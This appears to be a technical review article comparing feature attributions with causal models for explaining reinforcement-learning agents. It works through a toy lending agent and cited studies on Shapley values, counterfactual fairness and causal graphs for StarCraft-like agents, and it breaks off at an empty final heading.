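# Causal models of agent decisions compared with feature attributions: explanation, fairness and safety

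## Agents, feature attributions and causal models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes the state of its surroundings and chooses actions that affect the states it observes next. Such agents control traffic lights, assign medical treatments and decide on loans. Most learn their behaviour from data, and the result is usually a neural network that nobody can read line by line. Researchers explain an agent's decisions in two broad ways. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a decision, while a causal model describes what would have changed if an input, an action or a person's circumstances had been different. People disagree about which of the two an explanation needs, how far to trust either, and whether causal models should also define when an agent is fair or safe.

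### Agents and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Its standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines this process as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state is a list of features, such as an income or a pain score.

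The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It can name one action for each state or give a probability to each action. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the reward added up over time. Many versions, including the one in Deng, Jiang and colleagues' *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less. The return is then R0 + γR1 + γ²R2 + ….

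*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real agent of this kind, used in a medical trial called PowerED to share out scarce counsellor time among patients at risk of harm from opioids. Every week for twelve weeks, the agent gave each patient a recorded call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call, or a twenty-minute call with a live counsellor. The state was the patient's own report of pain and opioid use over the previous week, the actions were the three types of call, and the goal was to reduce opioid misuse. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which labels a case once, the agent could affect its own later inputs, because a call one week could change the patient's report the next.

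An invented lending agent is small enough to work through by hand. Every applicant belongs to a group Z, which is 0 or 1, and the groups are equally common. The applicant's first income, in arbitrary units, is

X1 = 4 + 2Z + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects the person's income. U varies continuously and symmetrically around zero, and it is 1 or more with probability 0.3. The agent reads income and nothing else, and it lends if income is at least 5. A loan raises the next income by 1, while a refusal leaves it unchanged, so X2 = X1 + A, with A = 1 for a loan and A = 0 for a refusal.

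Members of group 0 need U ≥ 1 to get a first loan, which 30% of them have, while members of group 1 need only U ≥ −1, which 70% of them have. The agent refuses one applicant with Z = 0 and an income of 4.5.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to an output. For an agent that plays a video game from the screen, the list is often shown as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels mattered most to the chosen move.

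Feature attribution measures a feature's contribution against a baseline. In the lending example, the average income is 5, and an applicant with that income gets a loan. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's output drops from 1 to 0, and the method attributes the whole drop to income because the policy has no other input. If the baseline is instead the average decision, the drop is 0.5, since half of all applicants get a first loan, and the method still attributes all of it to income. When a policy uses several features, the method needs a rule for dividing the drop among them. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's marginal contribution over every order in which the features can be revealed.

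Group receives no score in either comparison. That is correct, since the policy never reads it.

A program can compute these numbers from the policy and some inputs, without any account of what determines incomes or how a loan affects them. This makes the method easy to apply to an agent that nobody understands, which may be part of why attributions are so common. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, selected through 2024. Among those that explain an agent's choice of a single action, 54 score the importance of features, most often with saliency maps. Another 31 explain the action by what the agent expects to follow from it, and only five of those 31 use a causal model.

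### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation that computes each one from its direct causes and unobserved background variables (noise), and a probability distribution over the background variables. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give this definition in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* and write standard reinforcement learning problems in the same form. In their stockroom example, each day's stock, order and profit has its own equation, with noise for human error, demand and prices.

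The lending example is already such a model, with U as the noise behind income. Its causal graph keeps the arrows but leaves out the equations. Group points to first income, first income points to the decision and to next income, and the decision points to next income.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the model, that value replaces the equation that normally computes the variable. The effect of an intervention can be very different from what records suggest, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with the example of a clinic. Patients' ages are rescaled and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The doctors give treatment 1 to everyone under 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. On treatment 0 a patient recovers if younger than 0.4, and on treatment 1 only if younger than 0.4 − Δ, so treatment 0 is better by construction.

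When Δ is 0.2, the clinic's records show that 25% of the patients on treatment 1 recover. None of those on treatment 0 do, because the doctors gave it only to people too old to recover on either treatment. If the whole population got treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everyone got treatment 1, so anyone who learned from the records alone would choose the worse treatment.

A counterfactual goes further than an intervention by describing what would have happened in a particular case, with its noise held fixed, if one thing had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reasoning, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. "Will braking hard avoid an accident?" is a question about doing. Answering "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" requires taking a drive that has already happened and imagining it without the hard braking.

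Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. For the refused applicant, the question is what would have happened if Z had been 1.

1. Infer the noise. The applicant has Z = 0 and an income of 4.5, so 4.5 = 4 + 0 + U and U = 0.5.
2. Change the variable. Set Z to 1.
3. Recompute. Income is now 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5, which is above 5, so the agent lends.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to an invented tax case with a fraud-detection model. The equation for income is 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have earned 0.7. An auditor can then feed both incomes to the model and see whether its fraud prediction for Bob changes.

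In both examples the observed facts determine the noise exactly. Often they do not, and the first step then gives a probability distribution over the noise, which makes the counterfactual a distribution too.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual by these three steps and warns that the answer depends heavily on how the noise enters the equations. If membership of group 1 raised income by half instead of adding a flat 2, the refused applicant would have earned 6.75, and the agent would still have lent. If group did not cause income, and both instead depended on the neighbourhood where a person was born, changing Z by hand would leave income at 4.5, and the refusal would stand. Whether group mattered to the decision therefore depends on whether group causes income, which inspecting the policy cannot confirm. Data cannot always confirm it either, since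 two models can fit everything on record and still give different answers about a counterfactual.

The procedure itself also involves a choice. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that it keeps the background conditions the same in the real and imagined worlds and explains the difference by a changed law. For example, to work out what would have followed "had this applicant's income been 6.5", under the standard reading we set the income directly and leave the person in group 0. Under a backtracking reading, we keep the laws the same and suppose that something earlier was different, perhaps the group itself. Work on agents mostly uses the standard reading, as do the examples here.

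### Four questions about one refusal

"Why did the agent refuse?" can mean at least four things, and the lending example is simple enough to keep them apart.

| Question | Answer for the refused applicant | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which input did the policy use? | Income | The policy |
| Did group make a difference? | Yes, through income, which would have been 6.5 had Z been 1 | The policy, and how group affects income |
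| What would a loan have led to? | A next income of 5.5 instead of 4.5 | How a loan affects income |
| Why does the designer's objective favour refusal? | It depends on what the designer scores | How lending affects that score |

An attribution addresses the first. The other three need a causal model, whether someone writes it down or quietly assumes it.

On the second question, the attribution for group is zero, which correctly reflects that the policy does not use group, but a careless reader may wrongly conclude that group made no difference. PowerED carries the same risk. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. An agent that uses pain scores but not ethnicity could therefore underestimate their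 pain and give them fewer calls with a live counsellor. The arithmetic does not determine whether a difference that arises this way is unfair.

The third question concerns an action that the agent did not take. With a loan, the applicant's next income would have been 5.5, enough to qualify the next time. Without one, it stays at 4.5 and the agent refuses again. This fact comes from the equation for next income, which describes the world outside the agent and is not part of the policy. The answer is easy to work out in the toy model because that equation has no noise of its own. Real loans help some borrowers and ruin others, and it is much harder to work out which would have happened to a given person.

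The fourth requires looking at the reward. Suppose the lender scores the agent on repayments minus losses, and that loans to people with incomes under 5 lose money on average. A well-trained agent will then refuse an applicant with an income of 4.5, because refusal follows from the objective. If the score also counted the applicant's later income, lending might score higher. Income would be the decisive input under either objective, so an attribution for the refusal could be identical whether or not the lender cares about borrowers.

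### Counterfactual explanations without a causal model

The term "counterfactual explanation" can mislead. Many papers offer one, but often this is only the smallest change to the input that would alter the output, found without a causal model.

That usage goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender rejected a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. By their definition, the score would have been different if certain variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". They acknowledge that this ignores causal relations between the variables. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to lay people, and that people can use the simpler statements to understand a decision, contest it or aim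 for a better one. Saulières uses the term in the same sense for agents, to describe which part of the state one must modify to change what the agent does.

Such a statement has the advantage of always being true of the model, because it comes from the model's actual predictions, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes. For example, the refused applicant would hear "had your income been 5, you would have received the loan". But the statement belongs with the first question in the table, because it describes the policy and leaves out the world in which the applicant has to earn the extra 0.5.

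When features affect one another, advice based on changing one input at a time can differ from advice based on a causal model. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and a lender that requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs to raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. The total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000.

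In that case the advice is merely too demanding, but advice can also fail completely. In Karimi and colleagues' other example, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model recommends more elevation, but the air is colder there and the predicted yield stays the same. They prove that acting on the changed features alone in general produces the promised result only if those features don't affect other features. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related problem with software that forces feature values, giving the example of CERTIFAI, a tool that may produce cases that break the causal constraints between features.

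Wachter and colleagues still have a point about the difficulty of causal modelling. Valério and colleagues put the number of possible causal graphs over just ten variables at about 4.2 × 10^18. Practitioners rarely know for certain which graph is right, so anyone who insists on a causal model has to defend the one they choose.

### The positions

Some people think attributions suffice, because an explanation should report what the policy responded to, and anything further brings in assumptions about the world that may be wrong. Others answer that an agent acts to bring something about, so explaining its action requires a model of the action's effects. A third group prefers to test the agent itself by changing its inputs, internals or surroundings and recording what it does, and trusts an explanation only as far as it holds up in such tests. Others want causal models for more than explanation.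 Wang and colleagues use them to define fairness over a whole sequence of decisions, and Deng and colleagues' survey lists safety among the things causal models can improve in reinforcement learning. One person can hold several of these views. For example, an engineer may be content with attributions for finding bugs in a lending policy but still want a causal model before calling the policy fair.

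## The case for feature attributions

An attribution needs no causal model. Two auditors who disagree about why group 1 earns more will therefore get the same attributions for the lending agent if they use the same policy, the same applicants and the same rule for dividing credit among the features.

Defenders of feature attributions see their main strength as answering a question about a function that anyone can query, which can be done without first settling disputes about the world. Attributions also work for any agent. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that their method relies only on the policy, good or bad, and not on how the agent acquired it. Some rival methods need a model of the agent's environment, while others replace the policy with something simpler, such as a decision tree, which may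 not behave like the original.

### Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

For each pixel, many saliency maps show a gradient, meaning how fast the score for the chosen move would change if that pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Other maps record how the output changes when parts of the picture are covered.

A gradient describes only the slope at one point, which can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a saliency map would show the feature as nearly irrelevant. The lending policy is an extreme case, because its slope at an income of 4.5 is exactly zero even though income is the only feature it uses.

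Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. Feature i gets

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

With a baseline of 0, the feature in the example now gets the full 0.993. The scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, a property called completeness. A feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of zero, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

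The result still depends on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 1 to the second feature and 0 to the first. Both answers are correct, but they compare the point with different baselines. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is likewise informative about the model only when the methods share a baseline and their other settings. Such disagreement is common. In a comparison of six methods that they cite, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and impossibility theorems suggest that some disagreement is unavoidable.

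That defence does not cover every heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues, whose tests Sarpong and Commey review, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, failed, so its maps cannot explain what the network learned.

Integrated Gradients also needs a function with usable slopes, which a yes-or-no lending threshold lacks. Shapley values need only outputs.

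### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. The game has a set of players F and a characteristic function v, which gives the payoff v(C) that each possible coalition C would achieve. Player i receives

φ_i(v) = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining C. The first is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i.

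Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 seats, where parties A and B have 49 each, C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. No party can win alone, but any two can, so whichever party joins second completes the majority. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3, even though C has far fewer seats than A or B.

The formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

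- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between everyone taking part and nobody taking part.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. They start with a game that has value 1 if every member of some team T is present and 0 otherwise. By nullity, players outside T get zero, and by symmetry and efficiency, the members each get an equal share of the 1. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines the values for all other games. Anyone who objects to a Shapley value therefore has to reject one of the axioms or the characteristic function.

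For an agent, the players are the features of the state, and the payoff might be the probability of the chosen action. The policy gives that probability only when every feature has a value, so the analyst has to decide what the agent would do when a coalition leaves some features out.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

What a Shapley value means also depends on which payoff is being divided. Several research groups had run SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, on agents' policies or on their value functions, which estimate the return from each state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) worked out what the results mean in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and found that Shapley values of a value function describe neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance.

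One of their examples is a small grid in which the best move is always north. The returns from its four non-final squares are 8, 8, 9 and 9, so the estimated return is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. In the first square, learning the vertical coordinate y lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the agent already knows the horizontal coordinate x. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5. But the agent would have gone north and collected the same 8 without knowing y, so knowing it changed neither the agent's action nor its return.

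The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value function is zero everywhere and every square gets a score of zero. In the position examined, this includes the squares holding the opponent's two marks, even though the agent needs those marks to see that it must block a winning line.

The 2025 framework avoids the confusion by separating three things one might explain. Each has its own characteristic function, shown below for an agent that has policy π, is in state s and can access only the features in C.

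| What one explains | Characteristic function | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | E[π(S, a) given S_C = s_C] | The average probability of action a over the states the agent visits that match the known features |
| Outcome | E_μ[return from s] | The expected return under μ, which acts on the known features alone in state s and follows π everywhere else |
| Prediction | E[v̂(S) given S_C = s_C] | The average estimated return v̂ over the visited states that match the known features |

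For behaviour and predictions, the average gives more weight to states that the agent visits more often. Beechey and colleagues prove that the behaviour function has the lowest mean squared error of any approximation to the original policy that uses only the known features.

Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. The car receives a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for arriving. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip.

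The arrow and the distance each get 0.25 as explanations of behaviour for the right turn at the first junction. They get zero as explanations of the outcome, because a left turn would have earned the same. They each get −0.25 as predictors, because this sign indicates that the car is still further from its destination. At the second junction, they each contribute 2.5 to the outcome. A single list of "important features" would have mixed up explanations of behaviour, explanations of the outcome and predictors.

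A feature can make an agent perform worse. In a taxi game from the 2023 paper, an agent that has not yet picked up its passenger is more likely to drive to the destination if it knows the destination but not where the passenger is. The destination therefore gets a negative score for performance.

Most of these examples are tiny, and the main test is whether the numbers match what a careful person would expect. Minesweeper is a harder case, with about 175,000 states on a 4 × 4 board. One opened square got far more credit than the others. When Beechey and colleagues looked into why, they found that only that square determined where the second mine was.

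### What it costs

Computing these scores exactly takes a number of steps proportional to 2^|F| × |S|, where |F| is the number of features and |S| the number of states. With twenty features, there are more than a million coalitions, and each requires an average over all the states.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, approximate Shapley values with two neural networks. The first is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with random features hidden. Different states can look the same once features are hidden, so the network learns the average of their action probabilities, which is the characteristic function. The second network learns to produce the Shapley values of all the features in one pass. Explaining outcomes requires an additional network to estimate returns.

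A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, allowed the approximations to be compared with exact values. Their mean squared error fell below 0.01. On larger versions, with 24 to 36 features and from 4.3 × 10^7 to at least 2.8 × 10^11 states, the first behaviour network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew.

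This shows that training remains practical at that size, but it doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, because nobody can compute the exact values to check. The second network's low error there shows only that it fits the first network's approximations. A variant that replaces the first network with one randomly drawn matching state halved the total training time in the small game and was as accurate as training on exact values. A camera image has far more than 36 features, and Beechey and colleagues had already warned that scores for thousands of features might be hard to interpret.

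### Two ways to treat a missing feature

The lending agent shows how much attributions depend on the characteristic function. Suppose the state includes group and income, but the policy ignores group. The payoff is the chance of a loan for the refused applicant, who is in group 0 and has an income of 4.5.

One convention, conditional sampling, fills in a missing feature with values typical of people who share the known features. If all we know is that a person belongs to group 0, their income is drawn from that group, where 30% qualify. The other convention, marginal or independent sampling, draws the missing feature from the whole population regardless of what is known.

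| | Conditional sampling | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group known | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Income known | 0 | 0 |
| Both known | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of income | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value of group | −0.1 | 0 |

With two features, there are two orders to average. Under conditional sampling, income lowers the chance by 0.5 if revealed first and by 0.3 if revealed after group, for an average of −0.4. Group lowers it by 0.2 if revealed first and by 0 if revealed after income, for an average of −0.1. Under independent sampling, revealing group never changes the chance.

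So the same policy, applicant and axioms give the group feature two different scores. The nullity axiom doesn't determine which is right, because it assigns zero only to features that never change the characteristic function, and group does change it under conditional sampling. Independent sampling measures how the policy's output depends on each feature, while conditional sampling measures how informative each feature is about the decision. The two agree when the features are independent, but group and income are not.

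The best argument for independent sampling is that a feature the policy never reads should get zero attribution. Independent sampling also has a causal justification that requires no knowledge of society. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that Janzing and colleagues treat the numbers fed to a model as separate from the real-world features behind them. Independent sampling is then an intervention on the values "in the computer", as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) puts it, and not on what they represent. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that, unlike causal Shapley values, this approach needs no causal graph of the features.

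However, independent sampling can create inputs that never occur. In the road-sign example, it could create a sign with an arrow pointing right at 2 miles, which the car never meets. Beechey and colleagues consider behaviour on such inputs uninterpretable and mainly use conditional sampling. They add that neural networks tend to use every input a little, so truly unused features are rare. Unrealistic inputs also make explanations easier to manipulate. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that one can train a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so that its explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

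Conditional sampling has its own drawback, because it can give credit to unused features. The car steers by the arrow alone, yet distance gets half the credit for each turn, because on this route either one is enough to predict which way the car will go. Some auditors want unused features to get credit, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that this can be useful for people who study indirect influence. If a lender hid discrimination by dropping group and keeping income, an auditor could at least see from the −0.1 that group predicts refusals.

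However, it would not show that group causes them. The score would still be −0.1 in the variant where neighbourhood determines both group and income, if the same percentages qualified. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) therefore objects that conditional sampling treats correlation as causation, and concludes that nobody should use it when features are correlated.

That goes too far if the auditor only wants to know what group predicts. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) more sensibly holds that either convention can be right, depending on whether one wants to describe the model or the correlations in the data. For tables of correlated features, as in credit scoring, Sarpong and Commey recommend using independent sampling by default and discussing conditional scores where the correlation is structural and meaningful. For the lending agent, that would mean reporting −0.5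 and 0, then adding −0.4 and −0.1 with a note on what changed.

### Attribution, explanation and causal effect

Careful defenders of feature attributions claim less for them than many users assume. Sarpong and Commey use "attribution" only for dividing one prediction into a number per feature. "Explanation" is broader and includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. A causal effect is how much the output would change if someone intervened on a feature, and most attributions measure it only under strong assumptions about how the data arose.

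One misreading they list is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. For the refused applicant, income has a score of −0.5 or −0.4, but raising it by one unit, to 5.5, would change the chance of a loan from 0 to 1.

Beechey and colleagues are just as cautious about agents. They write that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning behind the agent's choices", and they treat any explanation based on the scores as a hypothesis to test. In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative scores for the outcome. A natural guess was that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which worsens the outcome if the square hides a mine. The outcome scores alone could not confirm this, so Beechey and colleagues computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square.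 The contribution was positive for the unopened squares, which was consistent with the guess.

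## The case for explaining actions by their effects

Someone who asks why the lending agent refused a loan often wants to know the purpose of the refusal. If the lender cares about profit, a natural answer is "to avoid a likely loss", which a feature attribution leaves out.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) draw on psychology to argue for explaining actions by their effects. They cite McClure and Hilton, who found that the goal matters most when people explain actions, and Lim, Dey and Avrahami, who found that people ask "why" and "why not" more than anything else. A trained agent's closest equivalent to a goal is its reward, but the reward is only a number. To give it meaning, an explanation needs a model of how the action changes things that people recognise, such as money or the size of an army, and how those changes lead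 to reward.

### Action influence models

Madumal and colleagues propose the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it, because actions such as building and attacking change the world in different ways. The variables with no outgoing arrows are the rewards.

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and fight. This version has nine state variables and four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack. Producing an explanation takes five steps.

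1. Draw the graph. A person decides which variables affect which, and under which action. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of army units only when the agent trains marines.
2. Fit the equations. While the agent trains, a program stores each state, action, reward and next state. It replays random batches of these records and updates only the regressions that belong to the recorded action. A record of building a supply depot updates only the equation that predicts supply depots from the number of workers.
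3. Trace the chain. The program starts from the variable that the action changes directly and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards. For a supply depot, the chain runs from depots to army units, and from there to destroyed enemy units and buildings.
4. Shorten the chain. The program keeps the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. Long chains lose their middle, but this one is already short enough.
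5. Contrast it with the alternative. For a "why not" question, the program works out a second set of values, for the action not taken, and keeps only the variables that differ.

In the worked example, the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The current state has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, with 10 enemy units and 7 buildings destroyed. The comparison state is the same except that it has 3 supply depots. A template turns this difference into the explanation that "it is more desirable to do action build_supply_depot" in order "to have more Supply Depots", as the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

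The comparison state has 3 depots but still has 2 barracks, and nothing further along the chain changes, which is odd if the state is meant to show what building barracks would have led to. Madumal and colleagues describe it informally as the best conditions for choosing the other action. On that reading, barracks would have been the sensible next step if the agent already had three depots. This is useful, but it describes when to build barracks, not what they would have achieved. The final sentence also omits both numbers, so the person who asked never learns that three depots would have been enough.

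The obvious weakness, which Madumal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the graph is drawn by hand. They argue that deciding the direction of each arrow is much easier than learning the full workings of an environment, and that people can check their choices against data. This is plausible for a game with nine variables and published rules. For the lending agent, however, whoever draws the graph has to decide whether group causes income, which is the dispute two auditors can avoid by using attributions.

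### Learning the graph from data

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) build the causal graph with statistical tests instead of drawing it. The graph links the variables at one time step, including the action, to the variables at the next. An arrow goes from a current variable to a later one only if the two remain dependent after the test accounts for all the other current variables.

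The tests need this condition because a policy creates misleading correlations. Suppose an agent opens a window whenever a light is on. The light then predicts a cooler room, although it doesn't cool the room. Once the test accounts for whether the window was open, the light no longer helps predict the temperature. Yu and colleagues prove that their rule finds the right arrows whatever policy collected the data, on two assumptions. The next-step variables must arise independently of each other given the current ones, and every independence in the data must come from the graph rather than from a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly. The proof concerns exact probabilities, so the tests can still miss an arrow when data is limited.

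A single graph for all actions doesn't yet show which arrows matter for the action in question. Learning a separate graph for each action would split the data into as many parts as there are actions, and it is impossible when the action is continuous, like the throttle of a spacecraft. Yu and colleagues instead fit one neural network per next-step variable, with weights that depend on the action. Each current variable i has a learned vector k_i, the action produces a vector q, and the weight of variable i is

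α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ_m exp(k_m · q)),

where the sum runs over the state variables with arrows into that next-step variable. Arrows with weights above a threshold stay in the graph for this action. The program then simulates a few steps ahead using the policy and follows the arrows from the present state to the reward.

One test case is Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task that gives 1 point for each new marine. A typical explanation for building supply depots covers four steps. The number of depots rises from 7 to 11 while money falls from 505 to 330. The number of barracks then rises from 1 to 3, and then to 6. Finally, the number of marines rises from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. This explanation is better than the earlier StarCraft agent's template sentence because it shows what the depots were needed for and how long the benefit took to arrive.

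Yu and colleagues tested the arrows in a small environment full of misleading correlations, where they knew the true dependencies. Their method recovered them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph per action and 90.0% for using the weights without a graph. In Build-Marine, using the weights alone also produced nonsensical claims, such as that supply depots naturally increase with time.

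The learned graph can still be wrong about the world. In Build-Marine, it has no arrow from workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to the agent having explored too little with extra workers. The graph would therefore mislead a reader who used it to learn how the game works.

There is a similar gap in a lunar lander task, where the tests found no causes for whether the craft had come to rest. The paper concludes that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. This goes too far, because too little data on what makes the craft come to rest is a poor basis for any conclusion about what the policy responds to.

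### CausalXRL

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to tying the arrows in a causal graph to actions in strategy games where one player commands many units at once. Attacking units are meant to destroy the enemy base, so an arrow from the units to the base's destruction adds little to what a viewer can see by watching. The paper's graphs for such games instead connect strategic features that experts choose, such as the number of units of each type.

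For every ordered pair of features, the program fits a model that predicts the change in one feature from the current values of the others. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, and it gives a range of estimates as well as a prediction. With x standing for the remaining features, the effect of the chosen feature is

f(1, x) − f(0, x),

the difference between the predictions when the program sets that feature to 1 and to 0. For a standardised count, this compares a value one standard deviation above average with the average. If the middle 95% of the estimates are all positive or all negative, the program draws an arrow.

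The n features form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of fits grows as n². Zhang and colleagues give a worst case of order n^(k+2) for methods based on independence tests, where k is the largest number of neighbours any feature has in the true graph.

They tested the method in four environments. To measure fidelity, they compared how often the method, a linear model and an ordinary decision tree correctly predicted the trained agent's action. To measure speed, they timed the method against PC and FCI, two standard algorithms that use independence tests.

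| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | accuracy | accuracy | accuracy | seconds | seconds | seconds |
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

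The decision tree does better in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and CausalXRL does better elsewhere by 2 to 6 percentage points. Its speed advantage is large in relative terms. With 14 features there are 182 ordered pairs, so half a second is under 3 milliseconds per pair, which is surprisingly fast for a model made of many trees. The saving hardly matters at this size, because few people would mind waiting 23 seconds for a graph they compute only once. It would matter with hundreds of features, but Zhang and colleagues list that scale as one of the method's remaining difficulties.

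The accuracy figures have two limits. The test left out every case in which the method found no cause for the action. It also used the arrows from the state's features to the action, which describe what the policy responds to, much as an attribution does. High accuracy on this test is therefore no evidence that the arrows between unit counts, which are supposed to explain the agent's strategy, are correct.

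Those arrows depend on the assumption that the features leave out no common cause. Zhang and colleagues justify this by stating that their pool of features includes all the relevant state variables, but their set-up gives reason to doubt it. They added elapsed time as an extra feature, because without it the model might have linked things that merely tend to happen at the same stage of a game. Time is one common cause, and there may well be others. The full state of MicroRTS, their main test game, is a 16 × 16 grid with 27 features per cell. The strategic graph includes only counts of units, so it leaves out their positions and health. If the agent trains more ranged units when the armies are close together, and close armies also destroy more of each other's heavy units, the graph will overstate the effect of ranged units on heavy-unit losses.

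Such an error can be large. In the variant of the lending example where neighbourhood determines both group and income, leaving neighbourhood out of the features would produce an estimate of 2 for the effect of group on income, when the true effect is zero. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Some of the arrows also depend on the interval used to test them. In one MicroRTS position, the graph has negative arrows in both directions between the agent's ranged units and its heavy units. Zhang and colleagues read the pair as a trade-off in what the agent prefers to build. When they repeated the analysis of the overall graph using the middle 99% of the estimates instead of the middle 95%, both arrows disappeared.

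They also report a successful prediction from the same position. The graph suggested that building barracks would lead to more ranged units and so to fewer enemy heavy units. A few steps later, a new ranged unit destroyed an enemy heavy one. This fits the graph, but it is one event in one game, and most people who know what ranged units do would have predicted it too.

### Modelling the planner

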